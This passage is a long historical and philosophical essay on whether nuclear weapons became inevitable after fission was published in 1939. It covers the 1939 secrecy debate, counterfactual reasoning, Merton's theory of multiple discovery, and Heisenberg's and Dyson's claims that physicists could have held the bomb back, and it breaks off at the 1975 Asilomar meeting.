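# Were Nuclear Weapons Inevitable Once Fission Was Published in 1939?

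## What physicists knew in 1939, and what the dispute is about

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium, into two large pieces, which releases energy. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found evidence for it in December 1938 and published it in January 1939. Some physicists, many of them refugees from fascist governments, saw that fission might make a bomb possible, and a few tried to keep their results out of the journals. In August 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. People still dispute whether secrecy could have changed anything. Some hold that the bomb was coming whatever the physicists did, some that a handful of physicists could have prevented it, and others that the bomb was inevitable but its date and first owner were not. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Lessons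 from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), treats the episode as a reference case for people now developing powerful technologies, including AI.

### From Berlin to Berkeley

Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. From 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired them at one element after another. Uranium gave a confusing mixture of radioactive products, which Fermi took for new elements heavier than uranium. Hahn, Strassmann and the physicist Lise Meitner agreed, and spent years in Berlin studying the products' chemistry. Meitner was Austrian, and Germany's annexation of Austria in March 1938 put her in danger. She escaped to the Netherlands that July and went on to Stockholm.

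Stuewer (1985), in *Bringing the news of fission to America*, used letters to reconstruct the following winter almost day by day. On the night of 19 December, Hahn wrote to Meitner that one product, which the Berlin group had believed to be radium, behaved like barium. A barium nucleus weighs little more than half as much as a uranium nucleus, and until then physicists had only seen nuclei lose small fragments. Hahn and Strassmann still sent off their paper on 22 December, but warned that a run of coincidences might have misled them.

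Meitner spent Christmas at Kungälv in Sweden with her nephew Otto Frisch, also a physicist, and on a walk in the snow they found the explanation. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid held together by something like surface tension. In a nucleus as large as uranium's, the electric charge cancels most of that tension, so the nucleus can stretch and break in two when it absorbs a neutron. They calculated that the two halves would repel each other with an energy of about 200 million electron volts, and that the mass lost in the split would supply that amount. A chemical reaction releases a few electron volts per atom.

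Frisch told Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the nucleus, in Copenhagen on 3 January. Frisch recalled in Frisch and Wheeler, *The Discovery of Fission* (1967), that Bohr struck his forehead and exclaimed "Oh, what fools we have been!" On 13 January Frisch detected the energetic fragments. He borrowed the word "fission" from a biologist, who used it for the division of bacteria, and sent two notes to the journal *Nature*, which printed them in February. Others had come close. In 1938 Irène Curie and Pavel Savitch in Paris had isolated a product that resembled lanthanum, barium's neighbour in the periodic table, but did not conclude that the uranium nucleus had split. Gottfried von Droste, a colleague of Meitner's, had looked for particles from irradiated uranium, but the foil he put over it was thick enough to stop the fragments. Fission would therefore probably have been found soon even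 if Hahn and Strassmann had been less careful chemists.

Bohr had promised Frisch to say nothing in America until the note was in press. He sailed on 7 January with a collaborator, Léon Rosenfeld, but forgot to tell him about the promise. They docked in New York on 16 January, and that evening Rosenfeld described the discovery to the physics journal club at Princeton. Henry Barschall was in the audience, and his *Reminiscences of the early days of fission* (1987) calls this the first that physicists in the United States heard of fission.

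After that the news crossed the country in less than two weeks. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces its spread from laboratory to laboratory. A group at Columbia University in New York detected the fission fragments on 25 January, and Bohr and Fermi announced the discovery at a conference in Washington the next day. On 28 January physicists at the Carnegie Institution in Washington and at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore confirmed it, and the *Evening Star*, a Washington newspaper, put it on the front page. Luis Alvarez, at Berkeley, learned of it only from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, and saw the fragments' pulses on an oscilloscope the following day. His colleague Robert Oppenheimer had at first "proved" that the process was impossible, but within minutes of seeing the pulses he suggested that it must also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs.

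The experiment spread quickly because a laboratory that already worked with neutrons needed only some uranium and an amplifier to repeat it. Physicists at the California Institute of Technology heard the news from Oppenheimer but continued their work on light elements instead. Even so, by February 1939 too many people knew about fission for anyone to make it secret again.

### The physics in plain words

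In a chain reaction, neutrons released by one fission cause further fissions. Its course depends on *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, runs steadily if *k* is exactly 1, and grows if *k* is above 1. After *n* generations, one fission has led to *kⁿ* others. With *k* = 2, eighty generations bring the count to 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

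Each uranium fission releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, but *k* is always lower than that because some neutrons escape through the surface, and impurities or the uranium itself absorb others without causing fission. A bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material in which a chain reaction sustains itself.

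Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau did in 1934, before anyone knew of a nucleus that could sustain one. The idea was no longer difficult after the news of fission. Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Oppenheimer each reached it independently within about a week, according to Ord.

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, forms of the same element with different atomic weights. About 99.3% is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. The other 0.7% is uranium-235, which fissions readily, especially when hit by slow neutrons. In February 1939, Bohr argued from theory alone that uranium-235 must be responsible for the fissions caused by slow neutrons. Experimenters confirmed this a year later, after Alfred Nier at the University of Minnesota had separated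 a small sample.

Because uranium-235 is so rare, anyone who wants a bomb has to either extract it from natural uranium or make plutonium, and both are laborious. Extracting it, which is called isotope separation, is difficult because uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical, so engineers have to sort them by a very small difference in weight. Ord puts the cost of this at about 60% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, and making it requires a reactor. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows the neutrons so that more of them reach the uranium-235 before the uranium-238 can absorb them. While the reactor runs, some of its uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and changes in two steps into plutonium, which fissions much as uranium-235 does. Because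 plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium by ordinary methods.

Ord arranges these steps as a tree. Any country that wanted a bomb needed the basic ideas of fission and the chain reaction, a large political commitment, and a programme of development. The programme could use either uranium-235 or plutonium, and the Americans pursued both.

### The published findings and the missing ones

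The atomic bomb depended on a series of discoveries rather than a single "secret". *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, lists these discoveries and divides them into published and unpublished. By his count, the published ones were artificial radioactivity (1934), the fission of uranium by neutrons (December 1938), and three findings that he dates to March 1939: that fission releases neutrons, that it releases two or three of them each time, and that uranium-235 is the isotope that fissions. The dates are slightly rounded; the Paris group's estimate of the number of neutrons, for instance, appeared in *Nature* on 22 April.

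The unpublished findings all came later:

| Finding | Who reached it, and when | What it was needed for |
|---|---|---|
| A reactor will run if someone finds a suitable moderator | Szilard; the Paris group; Werner Heisenberg in Germany; several Soviet groups (June 1939 to February 1940) | Plutonium bomb |
| Carbon is a suitable moderator | Herbert Anderson and Fermi, New York (spring 1940) | The easiest kind of reactor; heavy water also works, but was very scarce |
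| A reactor can produce plutonium, which should fission | Louis Turner, Princeton (spring 1940) | Plutonium bomb |
| It is possible to separate enough uranium-235 for an explosive critical mass | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, Birmingham (spring 1940) | Uranium bomb |

No single item in the table was necessary for every bomb. A country could build a uranium bomb with Frisch and Peierls's result and a very large factory, without ever running a reactor, or it could build a plutonium bomb without separating isotopes. But it needed either separated uranium-235 or plutonium, and in the spring of 1939, Weart writes, nobody had seriously considered isolating a substantial quantity of uranium-235 and nobody had discovered plutonium. The bomb physicists then had in mind was a mass of natural uranium weighing tons. Bohr, Fermi and the Paris group were all right to doubt that anyone would build that bomb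 for many years, if ever.

In 1939 several physicists saw serious obstacles to a bomb. At the end of March Szilard, the most worried of them, thought that a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane and would have to be carried by boat. Bohr told colleagues at Princeton on 16 April that separating enough uranium-235 would take "the entire efforts of a country". In June Peierls hesitated to publish a paper on critical mass, but went ahead because a chain reaction in ordinary uranium looked unlikely and separating uranium-235 looked impracticable. Less than a year later he and Frisch calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb.

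By 1939 the possibility of an atomic bomb was common knowledge. H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs into a novel in 1914. After the American Physical Society met in Washington at the end of April 1939, newspapers reported that its members had debated whether an experiment might blow up miles of the landscape. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person in 1939 could have known that such weapons were conceivable. Physicists could therefore no longer keep the idea secret, but they could still keep secret the reasons for thinking it would work within a few years, most of which nobody had yet discovered. Of the four later findings, Weart credits groups in four countries with working out that a reactor was possible, but names only one group for each of the other three. Those three may have been harder to find, or fewer people may have started to look.

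### The émigrés

Seven physicists who had left their own countries recur in the story.

- **Leo Szilard**, a Hungarian, left Berlin within weeks of Hitler's coming to power, and in 1939 led the campaign for secrecy from New York without a job or a home of his own.
- **Enrico Fermi**, an Italian and the leading experimenter with neutrons, emigrated because the new race laws affected his wife Laura, who was Jewish, and joined Columbia University in January 1939.
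- **Edward Teller**, a Hungarian theorist in Washington, sided with Szilard against Fermi on whether to publish.
- **Eugene Wigner**, a Hungarian theorist at Princeton, helped Szilard approach both British physicists and the American government.
- **Victor Weisskopf**, an Austrian theorist at the University of Rochester, put his name to the telegram that asked the Paris group to hold back its results.
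- **Otto Frisch**, Meitner's Austrian nephew, had to leave Hamburg in 1933 and moved from Copenhagen to Birmingham in 1939.
- **Rudolf Peierls**, a German theorist, was Frisch's host at Birmingham and his partner in the calculation of 1940.

### Three silences and four outcomes

"The physicists should have kept quiet" can mean three things, and they call for different people to do different things.

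Withholding publication works only if every laboratory that has a result agrees to keep it out of the journals. Szilard's attempt to arrange this failed in April 1939, when the Paris group decided to publish.

Withheld warning means that physicists do not tell governments that a bomb may be possible. A physicist can stay silent without anyone else's agreement, but cannot stop others who read the same journals from writing to a ministry. The German chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to their War Office two days after the Paris paper appeared on 22 April.

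Withheld labour means physicists refusing to work on a bomb. Badash and colleagues collected several cases. Joseph Platt turned down offers from the Manhattan Project and worked on radar. Volney Wilson did chain-reaction calculations at Chicago and asked to be taken off them. He changed his mind after the attack on Pearl Harbor and later worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. None of the refusals dates from 1939, and most date from 1942 or later, when the American project was already large.

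A physicist could want to keep fission research out of the journals and still want to tell a government about it. Szilard fought to withhold publication, and in the summer of 1939 he drafted the letter of warning to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed. He rightly saw no contradiction, because he wanted Germany to know less about fission and the United States to do more about it. If both efforts had fully succeeded, they would probably have affected which country got the bomb first.

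Silence might have had any of four results: no bomb ever; no bomb ready before Japan surrendered in August 1945; a bomb some years later, say in the 1950s; or a different first owner, such as Germany, Britain or the Soviet Union. These can overlap, since a long delay in America could have produced the last three together. A delay of a few months, though, might have kept the bomb out of the war and changed little else.

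Whether the bomb was "inevitable" depends on which silence one sets against which outcome:

| Silence | Outcome | What would have to happen | Was the bomb "inevitable" in this sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld publication | No bomb ever | Every laboratory in every country keeps quiet for good | Almost certainly yes |
| Withheld warning | No bomb in the war | The American project finishes some months late | Quite possibly no |
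| Withheld labour | A bomb some years later | So many people refuse that no government can replace them | Yes against a few refusals, no against a general one |
| Withheld warning | A different first owner | The United States starts late and a rival does not | An American bomb came first in any case only if no rival was close |

The first two rows show how two people can argue without disagreeing, if one calls the bomb inevitable and the other calls Hiroshima avoidable. Any competent laboratory could repeat the discovery of fission in days, and no agreement among physicists would have bound their students and successors forever, so it is very hard to believe that nobody would ever have found out that a bomb was possible. But the Americans tested their first bomb in July 1945, only about a month before the war ended, and the project could have missed the war for any number of small reasons.

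### What "inevitable" means

In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem defined an event as contingent to the degree that it is sensitive to initial conditions, and necessary to the degree that it is not. An inevitable event is then one that would still have occurred under many different changes to what came before it. This definition fits this kind of dispute because it makes inevitability a matter of degree that people can argue about with evidence.

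Inevitability is also different from determinism, the belief that each state of the world permits only one later state. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, asks us to imagine many possible histories that start close together. The end point was contingent if these histories drift apart, even if strict laws governed every step, and inevitable if they come together again, even if chance played a part. His example is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. If we know only that somebody would try to kill him that day, he could still have survived. The dispute is over whether the histories in which he lives also lead to the First World War.

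The comparable case in 1939 is the exchange of telegrams between New York and Paris. Nothing we know about the Paris group rules out Joliot-Curie agreeing to delay publication. If the United States would still have built a bomb in 1945 had he agreed, then that outcome did not depend on his answer.

Whether nuclear weapons seem inevitable depends largely on how one describes the event. *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (Ben-Menahem, 2009) treats necessity as a degree of stability and connects it with description. "Some country has nuclear weapons by 1970" is a broad description that a great many possible histories would satisfy. "The United States destroys Hiroshima on 6 August 1945" is so specific that a week of bad weather would have made it false. People who argue for inevitability tend to use broader descriptions than people who argue against it, often without noticing.

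Whether the bomb was inevitable also depends on the starting date. Bouterse points out that alternatives disappear as time passes, so an outcome can be undetermined in one year and nearly fixed a few decades later. For the bomb, the interval was much shorter. In January 1939 no government had a uranium programme. By the end of 1942 Fermi had a working reactor in Chicago, and the United States had committed to building weapons. A claim of inevitability that holds for 1942 may be false for 1939, or for 1934, when Fermi's group was splitting uranium without knowing it.

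Bouterse also notes that people who think the development of science is inevitable usually give nature as the reason, since inquirers will sooner or later discover how the world is. This is persuasive for fission, because uranium splits the same way in every laboratory, whether or not anyone publishes the result. It is less persuasive for the bomb, which also needed a government willing to pay for it, and the properties of uranium do not determine whether any government will.

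### What makes a good counterfactual

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some past event had been different. Some historians regard such claims as a parlour game. In *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning* (2016), Ben-Menahem answers that historians cannot do without them, because saying that a person or a decision made a difference implies a claim about what would have happened otherwise. She also argues that evidence can confirm or disconfirm counterfactuals.

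In 1996 the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out six tests for judging counterfactuals that scholars still use. Virmajoki's *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (2020) goes through them one by one. The first test, clarity, requires a counterfactual to specify exactly what changes and to change one thing at a time. "If the physicists had kept silent" fails this test because it doesn't specify which physicists, what they kept silent about, or until when.

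The next test, which Tetlock and Belkin call cotenability, is that the assumptions must be compatible with each other and with the change itself. Their example is the economic historian Robert Fogel, who argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast without railways. He supported this by supposing that the car would then have been invented earlier. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention that puts the car fifty years earlier should also predict the railway. Virmajoki thinks this objection is misguided, since one can stipulate that there are no railways and leave the theory unchanged. Still, the test exposes a weakness in some stories about the bomb. Fear of a German bomb made Szilard and his friends want to keep results out of the journals, and it also led them to warn Roosevelt. Anyone who imagines that fear of Hitler stops every physicist from publishing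 in April 1939 has to explain why the same fear does not lead them to approach their governments by the summer.

The best-known test is the minimal-rewrite rule, which tells the historian to alter as few well-established facts as possible. Reiss explains in *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History* (2009) that historians apply it by asking what conditions would have led to the change, and whether those conditions were likely, rather than by supposing a miracle. When the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong asked what would have followed if Britain had stood up to Hitler in 1938, he looked for other people who could have been prime minister, because everything known about Neville Chamberlain makes a bolder Chamberlain implausible. He found three, including Churchill. For 1939, a different answer from Paris is a small rewrite, since Weart suggests that the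 French would have taken the proposal more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to support it. A worldwide refusal by physicists to work on weapons while Germany was at war would be a very large rewrite.

Virmajoki does not accept the rule as universal, and argues that even a far-fetched change can reveal what an outcome depended on. Supposing complete silence, without asking how it came about, can show whether silence would have mattered. Only a more modest change to history can help show whether anyone could have brought that silence about. An argument that the physicists were to blame for the bomb has to show both that silence would have mattered and that it could have been achieved.

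Two further tests are whether the reasoning agrees with well-supported theories and with well-supported statistics. For the bomb, the relevant theories range from neutron physics to much less certain theories of how governments behave in war. The relevant statistics would include how often scientists make the same discovery independently, and how soon after one another.

Long chains of reasoning need particular suspicion because the probabilities multiply. Suppose that silence keeps the bomb out of the war only if Paris agrees to it, the other laboratories keep their word, no German or British group measures the neutrons for itself, and no government starts a programme for some other reason. If each step has a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The figures are invented, but they show how a story can be unlikely even when each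 step sounds likely. Even if all four steps happen, a silence that holds through 1939 can break in 1941, in which case it has only caused a delay.

Tetlock and Belkin's last test, projectability, is that the principles behind a counterfactual should also hold in other cases. The bomb suits this test better than most historical events do. Ord calls it something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers of the Second World War (the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan) made some attempt at it. The claim that a warning from physicists was enough to start a serious programme, for example, can be checked against five governments. The five cases were not independent, however. Britain sent its most important findings to the Americans, and Soviet spies took a great deal of information from both, so when two countries reached the same result, the second had sometimes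 followed the first.

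## The view that the bomb would have come whatever the physicists did

Before any government had decided to build the bomb, people were already arguing that physicists could not stop it. C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a physicist, edited the British science magazine *Discovery*. He was not alarmist about new weapons, and the introduction to his book *The Physicists* (1980) mentions a May 1939 editorial in which he tried to calm fears of air raids. But he titled his September editorial "A new means of destruction". A New Zealand newspaper reprinted most of it a week after Hiroshima, under the headline *Atomic Possibilities Were Not So Very Secret* (1945).

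Snow did not know whether a uranium bomb would work. The most eminent physicist he had asked thought it improbable, while others thought it practically achieved. Sceptics asked why the great uranium mines in Canada and the Congo had not blown themselves up long ago. But Snow was certain that if a bomb was physically possible, somebody would make one, and he wanted America to do it before Germany could. "There is no ethical problem," he wrote, because the principles were too obvious to keep secret and every big laboratory on earth would have reached the same result within a year. He expected people to use the bomb no better than they had used the aeroplane, and thought that after a short American lead it would pass into "less civilised hands".

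That July, the editors of *Scientific American* had reasoned in much the same way, in an editorial that Badash and colleagues quote. The editors wrote that a physicist might at first want to drop the subject, but would then see that this only left it to the "world conquerors". They added that physicists were "far outnumbered" and could not control a discovery once it was out. Badash and colleagues think Snow was right, and found that many physicists at the time shared his belief that some country would build the bomb if it was possible.

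After the war Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, supported the same conclusion with a specific case. Philip Abelson, a graduate student there, was already studying uranium bombarded with neutrons when Alvarez told him that fission had been discovered. By early February Abelson had identified iodine, a fragment of the uranium nucleus, from its X-rays. Lawrence concluded that if the Germans had kept fission to themselves, Berkeley would have found it "within a few weeks" (quoted by the historian Wellerstein, 2014, in the discussion of *A bomb without Einstein?*).

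This is believable, since each element emits X-rays of its own wavelengths and Abelson's method did not depend on guessing the right element first. But he made the identification after hearing about fission, and Lawrence was using the story to argue against secrecy in science, so "a few weeks" may be optimistic. Others used the same argument against secrecy. *Nuclear Energy Post-Hiroshima* (1945), by the editors of The New Republic, called scientific discoveries "nobody's secret" because different investigators had so often made them at almost the same time.

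Otto Frisch had a more personal reason to hold this view, because people often asked him why he and Rudolf Peierls had not kept quiet when they realised in 1940 that a bomb was possible. He answered that Britain was at war and that the idea was "reasonably obvious", so some German scientists had very probably had it too.

The view still has defenders. In Science News' *How understanding nature made the atomic bomb inevitable* (2020), Tom Siegfried wrote that nobody could have foreseen a bomb from the discovery of radioactivity or the neutron, but that "once it was known that a bomb was possible, it was inevitable." In *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak concluded that the bomb "truly was inevitable" because so many scientists, in six countries, had seen the possibility for themselves.

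### The argument from multiple discovery

Snow, Lawrence and Frisch all relied on the idea that if one scientist does not find something, another soon will. Sociologists call it multiple discovery when several people make the same finding independently, often at about the same time. The best-known theory of it is by the American sociologist Robert Merton. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, held that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Applied to fission, the argument goes like this:

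1. Scientists will make a discovery once the knowledge and tools for it exist and enough of them are working on the problem.
2. By early 1939 physicists in at least six countries had the knowledge, the tools and a strong interest in whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction.
3. If any one of them had kept quiet, another would soon have reached the same result.
4. Several governments would therefore have had the knowledge they needed for a bomb, whatever any particular physicist did.

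A good deal of evidence supports the general theory. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently, and Merton wrote that the historical record contains thousands. He added that the theory was itself an example, since writers had kept rediscovering it, and Francis Bacon had set out some of its main parts three and a half centuries earlier.

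One of Merton's cases is close to the secrecy Szilard wanted in 1939. The English scientist Henry Cavendish, who died in 1810, left many of his results unpublished. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that others later made the same discoveries without knowing of his. His silence did not keep anything from the world permanently, but it could delay knowledge of a result. Cavendish found what is now Ohm's law in the early 1780s, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827.

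The events of early 1939 fit the theory well. Only two people had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before fission was discovered, but three more did within about a week of the news. Badash and colleagues add John Dunning at Columbia, who noted on 26 January that neutrons from fission would make a "self perpetuating neutron reaction" possible, and Christian Møller in Copenhagen, who suggested the idea to Frisch. It made no difference that Frisch and Meitner had explained fission without thinking of a chain reaction.

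The next finding, that fission releases neutrons, came almost as quickly. By March three experiments had shown it, one by Joliot-Curie's group in Paris and two at Columbia, by Fermi's group and by Szilard with Walter Zinn. Alvarez was looking for the neutrons at Berkeley by early February. Szilard and Fermi were in constant contact, so the two Columbia experiments were not fully independent, but the Paris group worked independently of both. If any one of these groups had stopped work, the result would have come out at most a few months later.

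### How far the argument reaches

Merton went further and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so a discovery made only once is the exception and needs a special explanation. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes him calling this hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". It is hard to imagine what would refute it, because when only one person makes a discovery, one can always say that others would have made it if they had not read the first paper.

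Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to test Merton's claim on a large scale. They used citation data to find groups of papers that independently displace the same older reference, which they took as a sign that the papers serve the same purpose. They found that breakthroughs tend to come in multiples, but that the multiples are not independent of one another. This dependence matters for the bomb because scientists who have read the same papers and learned the same theory can also miss the same thing.

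From 1934 to 1938, leading groups in Rome, Paris and Berlin split uranium nuclei without realising it. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, lists the chances they missed to discover fission. The German chemist Ida Noddack pointed out in 1934 that Fermi had not ruled out uranium breaking into large pieces. Fermi knew of her paper and did nothing about it. He ran an experiment much like the one Frisch used to detect the fragments in 1939, but he had wrapped his uranium in aluminium foil, which stopped the fragments. Other groups apparently saw the large electrical pulses that the fragments produce, and blamed faulty electronics. In 1936 Strassmann thought he had found barium in irradiated uranium, and Meitner told him to throw the result away.

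They all made the same mistake because physicists believed that a nucleus struck by a neutron could not throw out anything heavier than an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons). George Gamow's 1928 theory supported this belief. It implied that a uranium nucleus was about 10⁴⁵³ times less likely to split into two equal halves than to emit an alpha particle. The theory assumed that the neutron interacts with one small part of the nucleus and leaves the rest unchanged. Bohr dropped this assumption in 1936, but neither he nor anyone else then asked whether the whole nucleus might stretch like a drop and break. Victor Weisskopf later argued, in *A peril and a hope* (1978), that theorists could have predicted fission with a little more inventiveness, and two of Fermi's collaborators have suggested that it could have been found by 1935.

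Somebody was almost certain to discover fission, but the date could easily have been different. The discovery was delayed about four years even though several excellent laboratories were working on the problem and nobody was hiding anything. Anyone who judges by the number of laboratories will therefore expect a discovery too soon.

The argument is harder to make for Frisch's "reasonably obvious" idea than for the chain reaction. The obvious way to use uranium-235 was with slow neutrons, which it absorbs most readily. But slow neutrons take too long to reach the next nucleus. The whole chain takes several milliseconds, and well before it finishes, the uranium gets hot enough to vaporise, expands and stops reacting. Frisch had recently explained this in a review article and concluded that such a device would be no worse than a pile of gunpowder. He himself missed the idea for a year before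 asking, in early 1940, what fast neutrons would do in nearly pure uranium-235, where about eighty generations could pass within millionths of a second.

Ord finds that the American programme did not consider a fast-neutron bomb for two years, until the British told them about it, and that the Germans probably never did. Besides the British, only the Soviet team definitely worked out the idea. Frisch's guess about German scientists was probably wrong, though it was reasonable for someone in Birmingham in 1940. The idea was still a multiple discovery, since two countries reached it, but Snow was wrong to predict that every big laboratory would do so within a year.

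Even when several groups do find the same thing, they may not do the same with it. The historian Spencer Weart studied a case in which wartime secrecy kept the groups apart, the four-factor formula for reactors. For a reactor so large that hardly any neutrons escape, the formula gives the multiplication number *k* as a product:

*k* = *η* × *ε* × *p* × *f*

Here *η* is the number of neutrons released for each slow neutron the uranium absorbs, and *ε* accounts for the few extra neutrons from fissions caused by fast neutrons. The factor *p* is the share of neutrons that slow down without being captured, and *f* is the share of slow neutrons absorbed by the uranium rather than by the moderator or impurities. A designer can measure or estimate each factor separately and see which one is keeping *k* below 1.

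In *Secrecy, simultaneous discovery, and the theory of nuclear reactors* (1977), Weart reported that physicists in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States discovered the formula independently at least six times. This strongly supports Merton, because these groups could not have copied one another. But most of them then ignored the formula. Only the French and Fermi's team in Chicago built it into their experiments, in entirely different ways. Weart concluded that simultaneous discovery does not show that physics had to follow one particular pattern.

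### Will some state always build what can be built?

Even if all the necessary knowledge was bound to come out by the early 1940s, some government still had to decide on a bomb and build the industry for it. Wellerstein argues that we learn about as much about an atomic bomb from Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*² as we learn about a ballistic missile from Newton's laws. The argument from multiple discovery to an inevitable bomb therefore needs another premise, that some state will build any powerful weapon physics allows. Barak's version of this premise is that "what can be built will be built". Snow also stated it openly when he wrote that an invention which physical laws did not prevent would "certainly be carried out somewhere in the world."

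The premise requires only one state to go ahead, so it is much more likely to hold than a claim about any particular country. Suppose that five countries can build a bomb, and that each has a 20% chance of deciding to build one in a given decade. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Over two decades it is about 89%. These numbers are made up, but the example shows why a bomb could still be built even if most states refused.

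Fear gives states a reason to build the bomb even if they have no wish to use it. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), written for the British government, argued that the most effective reply to an enemy's bomb would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". A government that accepts this has reason to build as soon as it suspects its enemy is building, and in wartime that suspicion is very hard to dispel.

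Barak also argues that the Manhattan Project was so expensive largely because the Americans were in a hurry and tried several methods at once. New technologies usually become cheaper to develop over time, so a weapon that is too expensive in one decade may be one that many countries can afford in the next. He thinks that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have come several years later, probably in several countries at about the same time.

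Germany is the hardest case for the premise. It had able physicists, a war and an early start, but no equivalent of the Manhattan Project. *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, in Physics Today, summarises the historian Mark Walker's conclusion that German officials and scientists believed nuclear weapons would not be ready in time for a war they expected to win quickly. A conspiracy of physicists to keep the bomb from Hitler played no part in their decision. A state can know that a weapon is possible in principle, have a use for it, and still decide it is not worth the effort.

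The countries that built bombs after 1945 all knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, so their programmes are weak evidence that another country would have built the first one if the United States had not. Before Hiroshima, a government had to stake a great deal of money on calculations. Siegfried notes that Werner Heisenberg, who had led German work on fission, quickly saw how a bomb was feasible once he heard that the Americans had used one.

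Fear also makes states' decisions depend on one another, so the simple calculation above can give a result that is too low or too high. If one state starts, its rivals are likely to follow, but if none has started and none suspects another, each can wait, and their delays reinforce one another. In 1940 British physicists feared a German bomb that was not close to existing, and this mistaken fear helped to start a real project. Snow's argument can have the same effect, because people who believe that somebody is going to build the bomb have a reason to build it first, and their belief then helps to bring it about.

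The premise also needs a date, since a weapon that no state has built may still come later. Even without the Manhattan Project, a bomb within thirty years of the discovery of fission was quite likely, because many states could have afforded one by then and would have distrusted each other. A bomb within seven years is much more doubtful, because only the United States, with British help, built one that quickly. Snow himself thought a six-month American lead worth having, which makes sense only if it mattered who built the bomb first.

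## The view that a few physicists could have prevented it

Snow thought that if a bomb was physically possible, no group of physicists could hold it back. The opposite view is that about a dozen of them could have done so in the summer before his editorial. Its best-known statement is in Jungk (1956), *Heller als tausend Sonnen*, a bestselling history of the atomic scientists by the journalist Robert Jungk, published in English two years later as *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*. Jungk describes Heisenberg's visit to the United States in the summer of 1939, when Heisenberg turned down a professorship at Columbia and met Fermi in Ann Arbor, Michigan. According to Jungk, Heisenberg later said that twelve people could still have prevented the building of atomic bombs that summer by agreeing among themselves.

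Jungk gives no date, occasion or source for this remark, and names only two of the twelve, Fermi and Heisenberg. He thought they should have made the first move. In his view, they let the chance pass because their political and moral imagination failed them and they had too little faith in the international traditions of physics.

### What Heisenberg told Jungk

After reading the book, Heisenberg wrote to its author in November 1956 and again in January 1957. Neither letter mentions twelve people. In *Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk*, he corrects many details, even the name of an English novelist, but does not disown the remark, which is weak evidence that he had said something like it. But his memories of 1939 do not fit the remark well. He remembered the meeting with Fermi but no talk of uranium, and he had not seriously considered that atomic weapons might be used in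 the coming war. If he was not thinking about the bomb, he could hardly have proposed an agreement against it.

Heisenberg remembered asking Bohr, on a visit to occupied Copenhagen in the autumn of 1941, whether all physicists might agree not to attempt a bomb. He reasoned that physicists could not have stopped a bomb that was easy to make, but that because it was extremely laborious, they had a choice in what to tell their governments. They could honestly say either that it would probably come too late for the war or that an enormous effort might produce it in time. Bohr thought it hopeless to try to influence what physicists did in each country.

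Heisenberg warned that his memory of the conversation might be wrong, and his account angered Bohr and Bohr's family. The remark about 1939 may be this idea from 1941 given an earlier date, but the letters are not enough to tell.

### Dyson and the biologists

The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the best chance had come earlier, in January 1939, when Bohr brought the news of fission to the Washington conference. He made the argument in his foreword to *Ending War* (Bruce and Milne, 1999), a book of essays in honour of the physicist Joseph Rotblat. Dyson later reprinted the foreword in a collection, and *The Scientist as Rebel* (Watkins, 2007), a review of that collection, sets out his argument. Nobody at the conference seems to have raised the ethical implications of fission or the need for guidelines that would apply to physicists everywhere. Bohr and Fermi argued instead about whether Frisch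 or Fermi's colleague Herbert Anderson deserved the credit for an experiment. Dyson wished that the conference had included Rotblat, a Pole who later left the Manhattan Project and spent the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons. On this account, the chance ended when Germany invaded Poland in September.

Dyson's model was how biologists responded to recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In an interview for Web of Stories, he compared its discovery to the discovery of fission and said the biologists "responded magnificently". In 1974 a group including the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to suspend the experiments that seemed most dangerous. The following February, according to Time's *Doomsday*, 134 scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks.

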